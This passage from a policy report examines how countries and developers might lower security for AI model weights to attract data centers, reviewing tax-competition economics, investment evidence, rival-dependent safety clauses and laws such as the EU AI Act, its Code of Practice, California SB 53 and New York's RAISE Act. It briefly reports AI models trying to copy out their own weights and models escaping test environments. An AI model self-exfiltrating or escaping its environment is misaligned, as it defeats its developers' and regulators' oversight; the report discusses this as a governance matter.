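The developer also weighs the risk of theft. If it bears 20% of the loss from a theft, the nine extra percentage points of risk at the lax site add $1.8 billion to its expected loss, so it will choose that site only if doing so saves more than that. For the world as a whole, the saving would have to exceed $9 billion to be worth the risk. If the saving falls between these two figures, the developer gains by choosing the lax site, but everyone else combined loses more than the developer gains.

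These results depend heavily on a few assumptions. The host would stop gaining from laxity if it bore more than about 37% of the loss, or if a theft cost the world more than about $740 billion. The amount of investment laxity attracts matters most. An increase of just over one percentage point in the host's chance of winning investment is enough for it to gain from laxity. If laxity attracts no investment, the host only takes on risk, and if laxity deters developers, the host loses investment as well.

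Now suppose the rival can lower its standard too. Two countries compete for the project, and each has a 50% chance when their standards match. If only one is lax, it has a 60% chance and the other has 40%. Each bears 5% of the loss from a theft, wherever it happens. This table gives what each country can expect, in billions of dollars, after subtracting its share of the expected harm:

| | B is strict | B is lax |
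|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A 9.95, B 9.95 | A 7.68, B 11.68 |
| **A is lax** | A 11.68, B 7.68 | A 9.50, B 9.50 |

A and B each do better by being lax, whatever the other does. But when both are lax, each has the same 50% chance of winning as when both are strict, and each is $0.45 billion worse off because the chance of theft has risen from 1% to 10%. Both would be better off if they could commit to staying strict, but neither gains by staying strict alone.

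### What economists have said about competition between governments

Economists disagree about whether this kind of competition harms the public. Tiebout argued in 1956 that it can be good for everyone. Wilson's *Theories of Tax Competition* sets out the modern version of the argument, in which local governments offer different combinations of taxes and public services, and people move to the place that suits them. If there are many places to choose from and each resident pays a tax equal to the cost of serving them, a central authority could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Later economists extended the argument to firms.

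Oates, by contrast, expected in 1972 that local officials who wanted to attract business would keep taxes low and provide less than the efficient level of public services. When every government does this, none gains an advantage over the others, and all their residents end up with worse services.

Zodrow and Mieszkowski turned this idea into a formal model in 1986. In the version that Wilson presents, many regions share a fixed amount of capital, which can move freely, while workers stay where they are. Each government pays for public services by taxing capital. If it raises the tax to pay for more services, some capital leaves and takes tax revenue with it. The government must therefore raise the tax further to cover the lost revenue, and residents pay for all of this through lower wages. It stops adding services at the point where:

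MB = MC / (1 − τε)

MB is the benefit to residents of one more unit of public services, and MC is the cost of providing it. The tax as a share of the total cost of capital is τ, and ε is the percentage by which demand for capital falls when its cost rises by 1%. If τ is 0.2 and ε is 1, the government stops increasing spending when another dollar would still bring residents $1.25 of benefit. If it raised the tax further, the capital that left would go to other regions and raise tax revenue there, but the government has no reason to count that gain.

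A security rule works somewhat like a tax on capital, since it raises the investor's costs at the site and provides something the public values. But in the model, the region's own residents enjoy all of its public services, whereas most of the benefit from guarding weights goes to foreigners. A host therefore has one reason to provide too little security even before it worries about investors leaving.

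Oates and Schwab (1988) applied this kind of analysis to pollution rules in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*. In their model, local officials set a tax on capital and an environmental standard, and they want investment because it raises wages. If all the workers in a place are alike and decide by majority vote, they choose the efficient standard and no tax on capital. If the place does tax capital, or if its residents have different interests, the standard is no longer efficient. Kunce and Shogren (2005) replied in *On Efficiency of Decentralized Environmental Regulation* that the efficient result is unlikely to hold once the model is changed.

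Oates and Schwab's more hopeful result is about local environmental quality. The people who breathe the dirty air also earn the higher wages, so they have good reason to weigh one against the other. With AI model weights, one country can earn the wages while others suffer the harm from weak security. Oates and Schwab's warning about taxes does seem to apply to weights, because a government that expects revenue from each new data center has an added reason to relax its rules.

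### A model of companies and governments

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) adds companies that plan ahead and try to influence governments. In the basic version of its model, a government first decides whether to regulate a technology within its borders. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still selling to the same customers. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its rule to activity in other countries.

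In the Kenyan example, the government might require strong protection for any weights kept in Kenya. The French developer could pay for that protection or stop serving Kenyan customers. It could also move its copy of the weights to a neighbouring country with weaker rules and serve Kenyans from there. Kenya could then extend its rule to every model offered to Kenyan customers, wherever the weights are kept.

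The second and third steps both have precedents. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use as a defence against copyright claims, and then offered its book search in Europe too. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centers, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires American companies to hand over data under a valid warrant wherever they store it. A developer's home country could use the same approach to regulate copies of the developer's weights abroad.

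In the second version of the model, companies can reward countries for lax rules by sharing some of the gains. Lancieri and colleagues' main example is Ireland, which presented itself as a place with low taxes and light regulation. Technology companies moved there, hired local people at high salaries and increased Irish exports. This encouraged Ireland to accommodate them further, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. Ireland's case is quite similar to that of the invented host above, although it involved taxes and business regulation, not the security of weights.

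Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, or they may agree on common ones. One large market's rules may spread because companies prefer to make a single product, as when Apple adopted the EU's required USB-C socket for iPhones worldwide. Or countries may insist on conflicting rules until companies leave some markets. For AI, they expect mostly conflicting rules, with occasional bursts of cooperation. They also mention the risk of a race to the bottom and see early signs of one in campaigns against privacy protections and AI safety laws.

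Their historical examples show that each step can happen, but not how often. The authors think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies know that governments can respond. Evasion is also harder for companies that rely on large physical assets, which the state can seize, than for those that sell digital products.

A data center falls between the two. The building can't move, but the developer can copy its weights to another country in hours and put its next building there. A host therefore has the least bargaining power before construction and the most just after it. The developer regains some power every three to six years, when the chips need replacing and it can choose where to send the new ones.

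### Whether lax rules attract investment

Economists have had the most opportunity to test this with pollution rules. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) compared American counties with stricter and looser air pollution rules. Between 1972 and 1987, the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably moved to the looser counties, so the national loss would have been smaller.

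Moving between American counties is fairly easy, however, because a company keeps the same currency, courts and customers. Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the research on American manufacturing in 1995 and found little evidence that environmental rules had done much harm to its international competitiveness. One explanation was that compliance made up a small part of most companies' costs. Later studies with better methods did find effects on trade. Whether strict rules drive companies away probably depends a good deal on the cost of compliance and the ease of moving.

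Ship registration is an extreme case of easy movement between countries. An owner can register a ship, mostly by doing paperwork, in a country that has no other connection to it, and that country becomes responsible for enforcing safety and labour rules on board. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register well over a third of the world's merchant tonnage. Low taxes and the freedom to hire foreign crews explain much of their appeal, so their share of tonnage doesn't measure how much owners value lax safety rules.

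Standards at these registers did not keep falling, because ships still have to enter other countries' ports. Since 1982, a group of mainly European maritime authorities has coordinated inspections of foreign ships. Inspectors can detain unsafe ships, and they inspect ships from poorly performing registers more often. Registers that want to keep their customers therefore have a reason to improve, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands have since ranked among the better performers.

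Token sales, in which companies raise money by selling digital tokens online, are similarly easy to move. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) explains why issuers might have moved to Europe after American regulators signalled in July 2017 that securities law could apply to token sales. A developer choosing a site for a data center can't move as cheaply, so lax security rules would probably attract less business than this case suggests.

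The closest evidence on this question comes from laws that restrict sending personal data abroad. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) covers data center openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. By 2024, 71 of these countries had adopted rules at least as strict as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Across all the countries, stricter rules were followed by 0.68 more data center openings a year, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. The clearest increase was about 1.3 data centers a year, a third more than before, in countries whose industries sell more directly to consumers and therefore probably handle more personal data. Countries whose industries are further from consumers saw no measurable change. There was also no response among cryptocurrency mining centers, which these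 laws do not affect, and no sign that countries gained at their neighbours' expense.

This is good evidence that strict rules don't always drive data centers away, but it doesn't show that strict security rules attract them. The data laws created demand for local data centers by pushing companies to process local customers' data inside the country. A security rule that applied only to sites inside the country would not create that demand, because a developer could serve the same customers from abroad.

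### What data center investors want

Investors seem to care most about getting a site running quickly. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over twelve years. In the United States it would be worth roughly $10 billion. They then estimated how much of that value various setbacks would destroy:

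| Setback | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| A one-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| A three-month delay | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Delays are expensive because a site can't sell computing while it waits for power. The estimated time from approval to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The United Arab Emirates also ranks first overall, with the United States second and Germany last.

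The model relies mostly on public data, and its authors call its conclusions tentative. It also describes a site smaller than those where developers now train frontier models. It leaves out security rules, so it doesn't show whether investors care about them, but it gives some idea of what such rules might cost.

IT equipment, mostly chips, makes up about 80% of the investment in a current AI data center. Security measures that added 10% to the cost of everything else would therefore raise the total by only 2%. A measure that delayed the site by three months would cost $178 million, more than half the value of the state tax incentives. Investors thus have more reason to object to slow security reviews than to the added cost of physical security such as thicker walls.

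A review delays a data center only if it takes longer than the other things the developer is waiting for. In Germany, where connecting to the grid can take up to seven years, inspectors could probably finish long before the site had power. In a country that builds quickly, the same review could delay the opening. Governments that are already best at attracting data centers may therefore be the most tempted to skip it.

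The temptation grows with the size of the data center. In the invented example, the developer would accept the lax site only if doing so saved it at least $1.8 billion. A 100-megawatt data center would lose that much after more than three years of delay. If losses grow in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt data center loses $5.5 billion for each year of delay, so opening about four months sooner would save enough for the developer to accept the lax site.

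The incentives that governments advertise mostly concern power, permits and taxes. The same Carnegie Endowment paper lists several. India offers a twenty-year tax holiday, which could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. The United Kingdom promises cheaper electricity and grid connections up to five years sooner in its AI Growth Zones. France has chosen sites where it has already dealt with the land permits, and the Nordic countries have offered low-tax energy and faster permitting. The stated aim of each offer is to attract or speed up investment, and none of them, as the paper describes them, lowers a security requirement.

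Countries can also compete by offering capital and little regulatory procedure. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes non-democratic countries that have money, available energy and flexible regulation, and that want to build frontier-scale data centers. The Carnegie paper calls regulatory processes in the Gulf states "swift or nonexistent". A government there might be able to offer speed without lowering a standard, because it may have little review to remove.

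A government that can shorten its own procedures can ask for something in return. The Carnegie paper suggests faster review for projects that use clean energy or pay for grid upgrades, and a host government could offer the same to projects with strong security. A developer that got its permit three months sooner would gain about $178 million, which could pay for a good deal of security.

Strict security could also bring in customers. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the value of the site by about 8.5%, or $850 million, which is more than it would lose from a one-year delay. A strict host could therefore compete with a faster one if banks and governments would pay that much extra for a well-protected site, but nobody seems to have shown that they would.

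Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further, arguing that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. He cites a study in which fintech companies raised 15% more money after joining a regulatory sandbox. But those companies got a supervised path into the market, which is different from an expensive security requirement. Abiri also cites Lancieri and colleagues for the claim that a race to the bottom defeats itself, but they only name such a race as a risk. His point about uncertainty is reasonable, though it supports clear rules more than strict ones.

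### Forces that push standards up

Developers have their own reasons to protect their weights. Customers pay for a frontier model because they can't get the same thing elsewhere, and theft of the weights could end that exclusivity. A developer that has spent billions on a model is unlikely to put it in an obviously insecure building to save a little on guards.

This interest has limits. A developer whose weights are stolen loses some business and perhaps some reputation, but it doesn't pay for the damage if someone uses the stolen copy in a cyberattack. It also has less reason to keep the weights secret as open models catch up, though the copy may still be dangerous. The company that owns the building has even less at stake, unless its contract with the developer makes it pay for a breach.

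A developer might still use the same protection everywhere for convenience. It can design its encryption and software once and require them at every site, so the strictest host country's rules could improve protection in other countries too. This works less well for guards, building inspections and staff vetting, which each site has to arrange locally.

Governments with large markets can apply pressure from outside, as the port inspectors did with ships. The EU already applies some of its AI rules to any developer that sells in its market, wherever the developer is based. If a market is large enough, a developer will lose more by leaving it than it saves by operating where standards are lax. Port inspectors could check ships when they docked, but a government would need another way to check security in a data center it doesn't control.

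Chip suppliers have more direct leverage, because a data center without advanced chips is of little use for frontier AI. As in the Kenyan case, the supplier's government can attach security conditions to export licences and withhold later shipments. In the invented example, a one-in-seven chance of losing the chips, and with them the whole $20 billion project, would cancel out the $1.73 billion the host gained by lowering its standard.

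Suppliers can weaken this leverage by using it too much or by competing for sales. Egan warns that heavy reliance on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage other countries to build supply chains outside American control. The United States capped chip exports to most countries in January 2025 and later rescinded the policy. The Carnegie paper suggests a gentler approach, in which allies negotiate common standards, including for data center security, in return for preferential access to chips. This would suit a host that wants chips more than the freedom to have lax security, but it would have less influence on one that could buy good enough chips elsewhere.

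### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers face a similar problem with each other. A company that spends heavily on safety may fall behind one that doesn't, and some developers have written this possibility into their policies.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

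The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a similar clause. It said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, which recommends security levels for weights, says that the company's adoption of these measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

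The reasoning behind these clauses is weaker for theft than it first appears. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 1% chance of losing its weights. If one lets its chance rise to 10%, the chance of at least one theft rises by 8.9 percentage points. If the rival was already at 10%, the same decision adds 8.1 points. The increase is small only when a theft from the rival is almost certain, such as 0.9 points when the rival is at 90%. The same arithmetic applies to a government that excuses its lax standard by pointing to a neighbour's.

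A clause of this kind is easiest to justify when the rival has published its weights, because a thief then gains little by stealing an equivalent closed model. It is much harder to justify when the rival also keeps its weights closed, because developers publish so little about their security that a company would often have to guess whether its rival had done less.

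## What the law requires of developers in different countries

A developer can relax its own safety policy when a rival does less, but it still has to follow the law. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models from theft, and a code of practice describes how. California and New York require large developers to publish their security practices. Elsewhere, governments rely mainly on voluntary guidance or on general cybersecurity law, which treats model weights much like any other file.

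### The EU's duty to protect a model

The EU's AI Act deals with model theft in a single line. Article 55(1)(d), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. Models with systemic risk are those advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The usual test is whether training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

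The article doesn't mention weights, but recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets to provide this protection. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties on their own. A developer therefore has a legal duty to protect its model adequately, but the Act doesn't define "adequate".

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Open models will probably have overtaken many of those older models before the deadline, so the two-year delay matters less for weight security than it otherwise would.

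### The attacker a developer must stop

The detail comes from the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, and those that don't must show it another way.

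Under the Code, each developer sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code describes the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, and who start with substantial hacking infrastructure but no access to the target. This is very close to RAND's description of a criminal syndicate, so the Code's firm minimum is about SL3.

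The SL5 standard assumes an attacker with about a hundred times as many people and roughly a thousand times as much money as this one.

The threats a developer must plan for under the Code can include state attackers, because the security goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", given the model's current and expected capabilities. A developer whose model was unusually good at hacking would find it hard to argue that no intelligence agency would want it. But the developer makes the initial judgement about which attackers to expect, and the Code sets no capability threshold at which SL4 or SL5 becomes mandatory.

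The Code's definition of insider threats covers employees who steal, spies who have joined the company, accidental leaks, and AI models that try to copy their own weights. The Code is older than the first version of the SL5 standard but goes further in addressing models that try to copy themselves.

### The measures in the Code

The Code pairs each security objective with a measure that should achieve it. To keep track of copies, a developer maintains a secure register of every device and location where it stores weights. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and decrypts them only for legitimate use, in memory that doesn't keep the data afterwards. It also limits who can enter its data centers and inspects them for intruders and unauthorised devices.

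Other measures concern people and software. The developer checks at least every six months who and what has access to the weights, and reviews any software interface that can reach them. It runs background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access. It trains staff to recognise insider threats, tests the integrity of personnel from time to time, and isolates models so that they can't easily copy themselves out.

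The Code also includes confidential computing and output limits, both of which RAND places at SL4, but its versions are looser than RAND's. Developers use confidential computing only "as appropriate", and limiting the output rate is one suggested way to make an interface safer, whereas RAND wanted a limit that the hardware enforces. The Code has no general requirement for two people to approve access, no shielding requirement and no figure for how much data may leave.

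The lack of figures was deliberate, at least in part. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) told readers not to expect key performance indicators in the final text. Developers can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. This lets them adopt better technology, such as a secure weight module if one becomes available, without waiting for a new code. It also means two signatories can protect similar models quite differently.

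The security chapter's requirements are the same for every host country. The French developer in the earlier example must list the copy in Kenya in its register, and a Singaporean technician who could access the weights would probably count as a contractor who needs a background check. The Code doesn't require developers to consider whether the Kenyan authorities could seize the machines, so a developer would have to raise that risk itself when it decides which attackers to expect.

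### Who checks the developer's work

A developer reports its security goal and measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In the report, the developer explains how the measures meet the goal and how far they follow outside guidance, such as RAND's 2024 report, which the Code gives as an example. The developer normally submits its report by the time the model goes on the market, but can take up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith.

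The AI Office sees the full report unless national security law requires redactions. A government that treated a developer's defences for its model weights as secret could therefore keep the EU from seeing those defences, even if the weights were in a European data center.

The Code's provisions for outside inspection are weaker than those for outside reporting. It recommends regular independent security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and the developer initially decides whether it is. The public gets at most a summary, without details that would help an attacker.

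The Code also sets deadlines for reporting a theft. A developer must report a serious breach involving its model, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Five days is too slow to stop a transfer that may take only hours, but a prompt report could help other developers fix the same vulnerability.

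### The exemption for models behind open ones

The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The commitment can therefore expire without any government changing its rules. If the best open models trail a closed model by nine months, the Code stops requiring protection for the closed model about nine months after its release. An open release by a Chinese developer could end a French developer's commitment. But a developer probably keeps its next model on the same systems, so it has little reason to remove the security measures when one model becomes exempt.

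Comparing a closed model with an open one is hard, because an open model such as Kimi K3 can be better at some tasks and worse at others. The commitment doesn't specify which tasks count. If a closed model is worse than an open one at programming but better at designing viruses, it would be safer to keep protecting it, because a thief could still gain a dangerous ability that the open model lacks.

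The exemption also does not address what a rival could learn about the developer's methods from an outdated model's weights. But this is mostly a commercial problem for the developer, which has its own reasons to deal with it.

### Who signed

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers weights. Meta and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek aren't on the list.

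Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a covered model on the EU market, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. A developer's decision not to sign therefore matters less than it would if the commitment were purely voluntary, though it does lose the convenience of an agreed method for complying. Signatories could still be in breach, because following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

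CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, and suggested that it could shape expectations elsewhere. If it did, countries with no standard for weight security would adopt something like SL3, but governments might also be encouraged to treat SL3 as sufficient.

### Enforcement since August 2026

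The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq describes one set of requests as covering how developers protect models against physical, human and AI-related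 risks. The Commission therefore asked about security within a month of gaining the power to do so.

The full list of recipients is not public. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among those asked for information. So the Commission has used these powers on companies outside the EU, including some from China, whose leading developers have not signed the Code.

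In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about models that had escaped their test environments, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. These incidents were not confirmed thefts of weights, but the Commission might also learn of a theft from the press.

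It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model before its release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported questions about whether the Act applies to models that escape a test. This also matters for weight security, because a developer's most valuable model may be unreleased. The Code applies throughout a model's life, including development, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that the developer never intends to sell in the EU.

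The European Commission has said it prefers to begin with technical discussions with developers. Virkkunen told reporters that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations can follow, so fines are unlikely to be the Commission's first response. Starting with discussions may be a sensible way to fix weak security quickly, since a developer is more likely to admit a problem there than in a legal dispute.

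Staffing could limit how much the AI Office can check, because its staff need expertise to read a security report and much more to verify it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

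### California's duty to publish a plan

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to BillTrack50, its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California requires these developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover the developer's cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The EU, by contrast, addresses weight security only in a recital and a voluntary code.

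The word "unreleased" is ambiguous. The more natural reading covers any weights the developer hasn't published, including those behind a service with millions of users, since a company can release a service without releasing its weights. This reading also matches the Code, which requires protection until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. The word could also mean only the weights of a model that nobody outside the company can use yet, but that would leave out nearly every copy that serves customers, and those are the copies most likely to be abroad.

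SB 53 does not specify how well developers must protect model weights. A developer must follow its own framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. A company that promises SL4 but delivers SL3 could face a penalty, while one that promises and delivers SL2 would not, at least for that reason. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. Developers also have a reason to promise more, because they must publish their frameworks and customers and journalists can compare them. However, the law lets developers redact details whose disclosure would weaken their security.

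SB 53's duty to report thefts is narrow. The law counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose frontier model was stolen might have nothing to report under this part of the law until someone got hurt. Other parts of the definition cover some dangerous events, but a theft alone could fall outside all of them. The Code's five-day rule is much better suited to theft because the developer doesn't have to wait for evidence of injury.

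The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the legislature's findings. In them, the legislature says it intended to create more transparency and acknowledges that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and need further legislation. The law was not designed as a security standard, but it does seem to raise security a little, since large developers now have to make a promise and keep it.

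Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, argues that the law should require reasonable protections and let agencies set standards. A weak plan would then not be enough to comply. But a court may not define "reasonable" until after a theft. An agency standard would avoid both problems if the agency kept it current.

### New York and Illinois

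New York nearly chose the stronger approach. The original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, required large developers to maintain and publish a safety protocol that included "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to a model's weights among the incidents developers had to report. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* also describes a yearly audit by an independent third party.

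Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law, SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the new clause on unreleased weights, which is nearly identical to the one in SB 53. The main duties will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with revenue above $500 million.

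The amendments weakened the security requirements by replacing developers' duty to have reasonable protections with a duty to describe the protections they choose. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that Hochul thought the original version lacked "adequate specificity" and that the amendments addressed this by aligning it with California's law. The recorded reasons don't mention data centers. Matching another state's rules can lower a standard whatever the motive, but it also has a benefit here, because a developer with the same duties in both states has less to gain from playing one against the other.

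New York could still restore some of what it gave up. Its Department of Financial Services, which has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for almost a decade, can write rules under the act. If those rules defined good practice for securing weights, they could turn a duty to describe security into something closer to a minimum standard.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor can find out whether a developer follows its published plan, which readers can't learn from the plan itself. But auditing a developer against its own plan can't strengthen a weak plan.

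The federal government may also challenge state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest them in court. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the states as creating a regulatory approach in the absence of federal legislation. If the courts or Congress removed the state rules without replacing them, large American developers would no longer be subject to the clearest American duties that explicitly cover their model weights.

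### Federal policy in the United States

The US federal government has focused mostly on the copies of model weights it uses itself. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers used by the military and intelligence agencies. These data centers are meant to resist the most determined and capable state attackers, which is roughly the aim of SL5. The plan also proposes that agencies work with commercial developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders, but it doesn't propose making that protection compulsory.

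Congress took a similar approach in the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, including their weights, and to apply it through contracts. Developers would have to meet those terms only if they wanted military customers, though those that sell only to the public could choose to use the same protection.

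This could still improve security outside government, because a standard backed by the Defense Department might become the obvious choice for banks and other careful customers.

The federal government also issued an executive order on 2 June 2026 and reached a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September. An executive order can direct agencies and change what they demand in contracts, but it generally needs a statute behind it to impose a new duty on private companies. The accord depends on the companies choosing to comply. Neither can replace a law that requires every frontier developer to reach a stated level of security.

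### Other countries that host or want data centers

Outside the EU and the United States, the documents that mention model weights are mostly voluntary. The G7's code of conduct from October 2023, which Japan led and the United Kingdom supported, encourages developers to secure model weights. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights", but no government can fine them for breaking that promise. The companies included Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

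The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and the government intended it to feed into a global standard for baseline security. Binding rules are more likely to affect model weights by regulating the data centers that hold them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to keep essential services secure rather than to keep model weights secret, covers data centers of one megawatt or more. As introduced in November 2025, it allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

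South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks and have a system for handling safety incidents. The Act doesn't mention model weights, though a developer could hardly assess the risks of a dangerous model without considering theft. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no fines.

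China regulates AI services heavily, but mostly for reasons other than protecting model weights. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and focus largely on content, training data and users' rights. General cybersecurity law requires operators to protect their networks according to how important they are, so a closed Chinese model would get some legal protection as part of an important network, even without a specific rule for weights. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance, recognises that attackers could steal a model's parameters.

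Singapore and India also rely on broader law. Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to let it regulate major cloud and data center providers, and it offers voluntary guidelines on securing AI. India's AI guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws. Since 2022, one of these has required data centers and other companies to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. An Indian operator that noticed a theft of weights would probably have to report it sooner than a European developer would.

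The Gulf states have general cybersecurity rules too. Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority sets controls for government bodies and critical infrastructure, and the UAE has information security standards for critical organizations. These rules don't mention weights, but they could improve a data center's defenses. Saudi Arabia also published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would allow some data centers to operate under a foreign country's law. Those data centers could then face stricter or looser requirements than Saudi Arabia's, depending on the country.

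None of the laws described for these eight countries sets a specific level of protection for model weights. A technical standard, a site licence or a confidential agreement could still set one, so a developer can't rely on the main statute alone to find out how well it must protect a copy.

### The rules side by side

The table covers binding law and the EU's voluntary code. "Operations" refers to the arithmetic used in training.

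| Rule | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | Names weights? | Level of protection | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers on the EU market | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | In a recital | "Adequate" | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Same, unless a better open model exists | Yes, as "parameters" | At least about SL3 | Report to AI Office; some external reviews | None of its own |
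| California SB 53 | Developers with revenue over $500 million | 10²⁶ operations | Yes, if unreleased | Set by the developer | No compulsory security audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers with revenue over $500 million | 10²⁶ operations and a link to New York | Yes, if unreleased | Set by the developer, unless new rules add more | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
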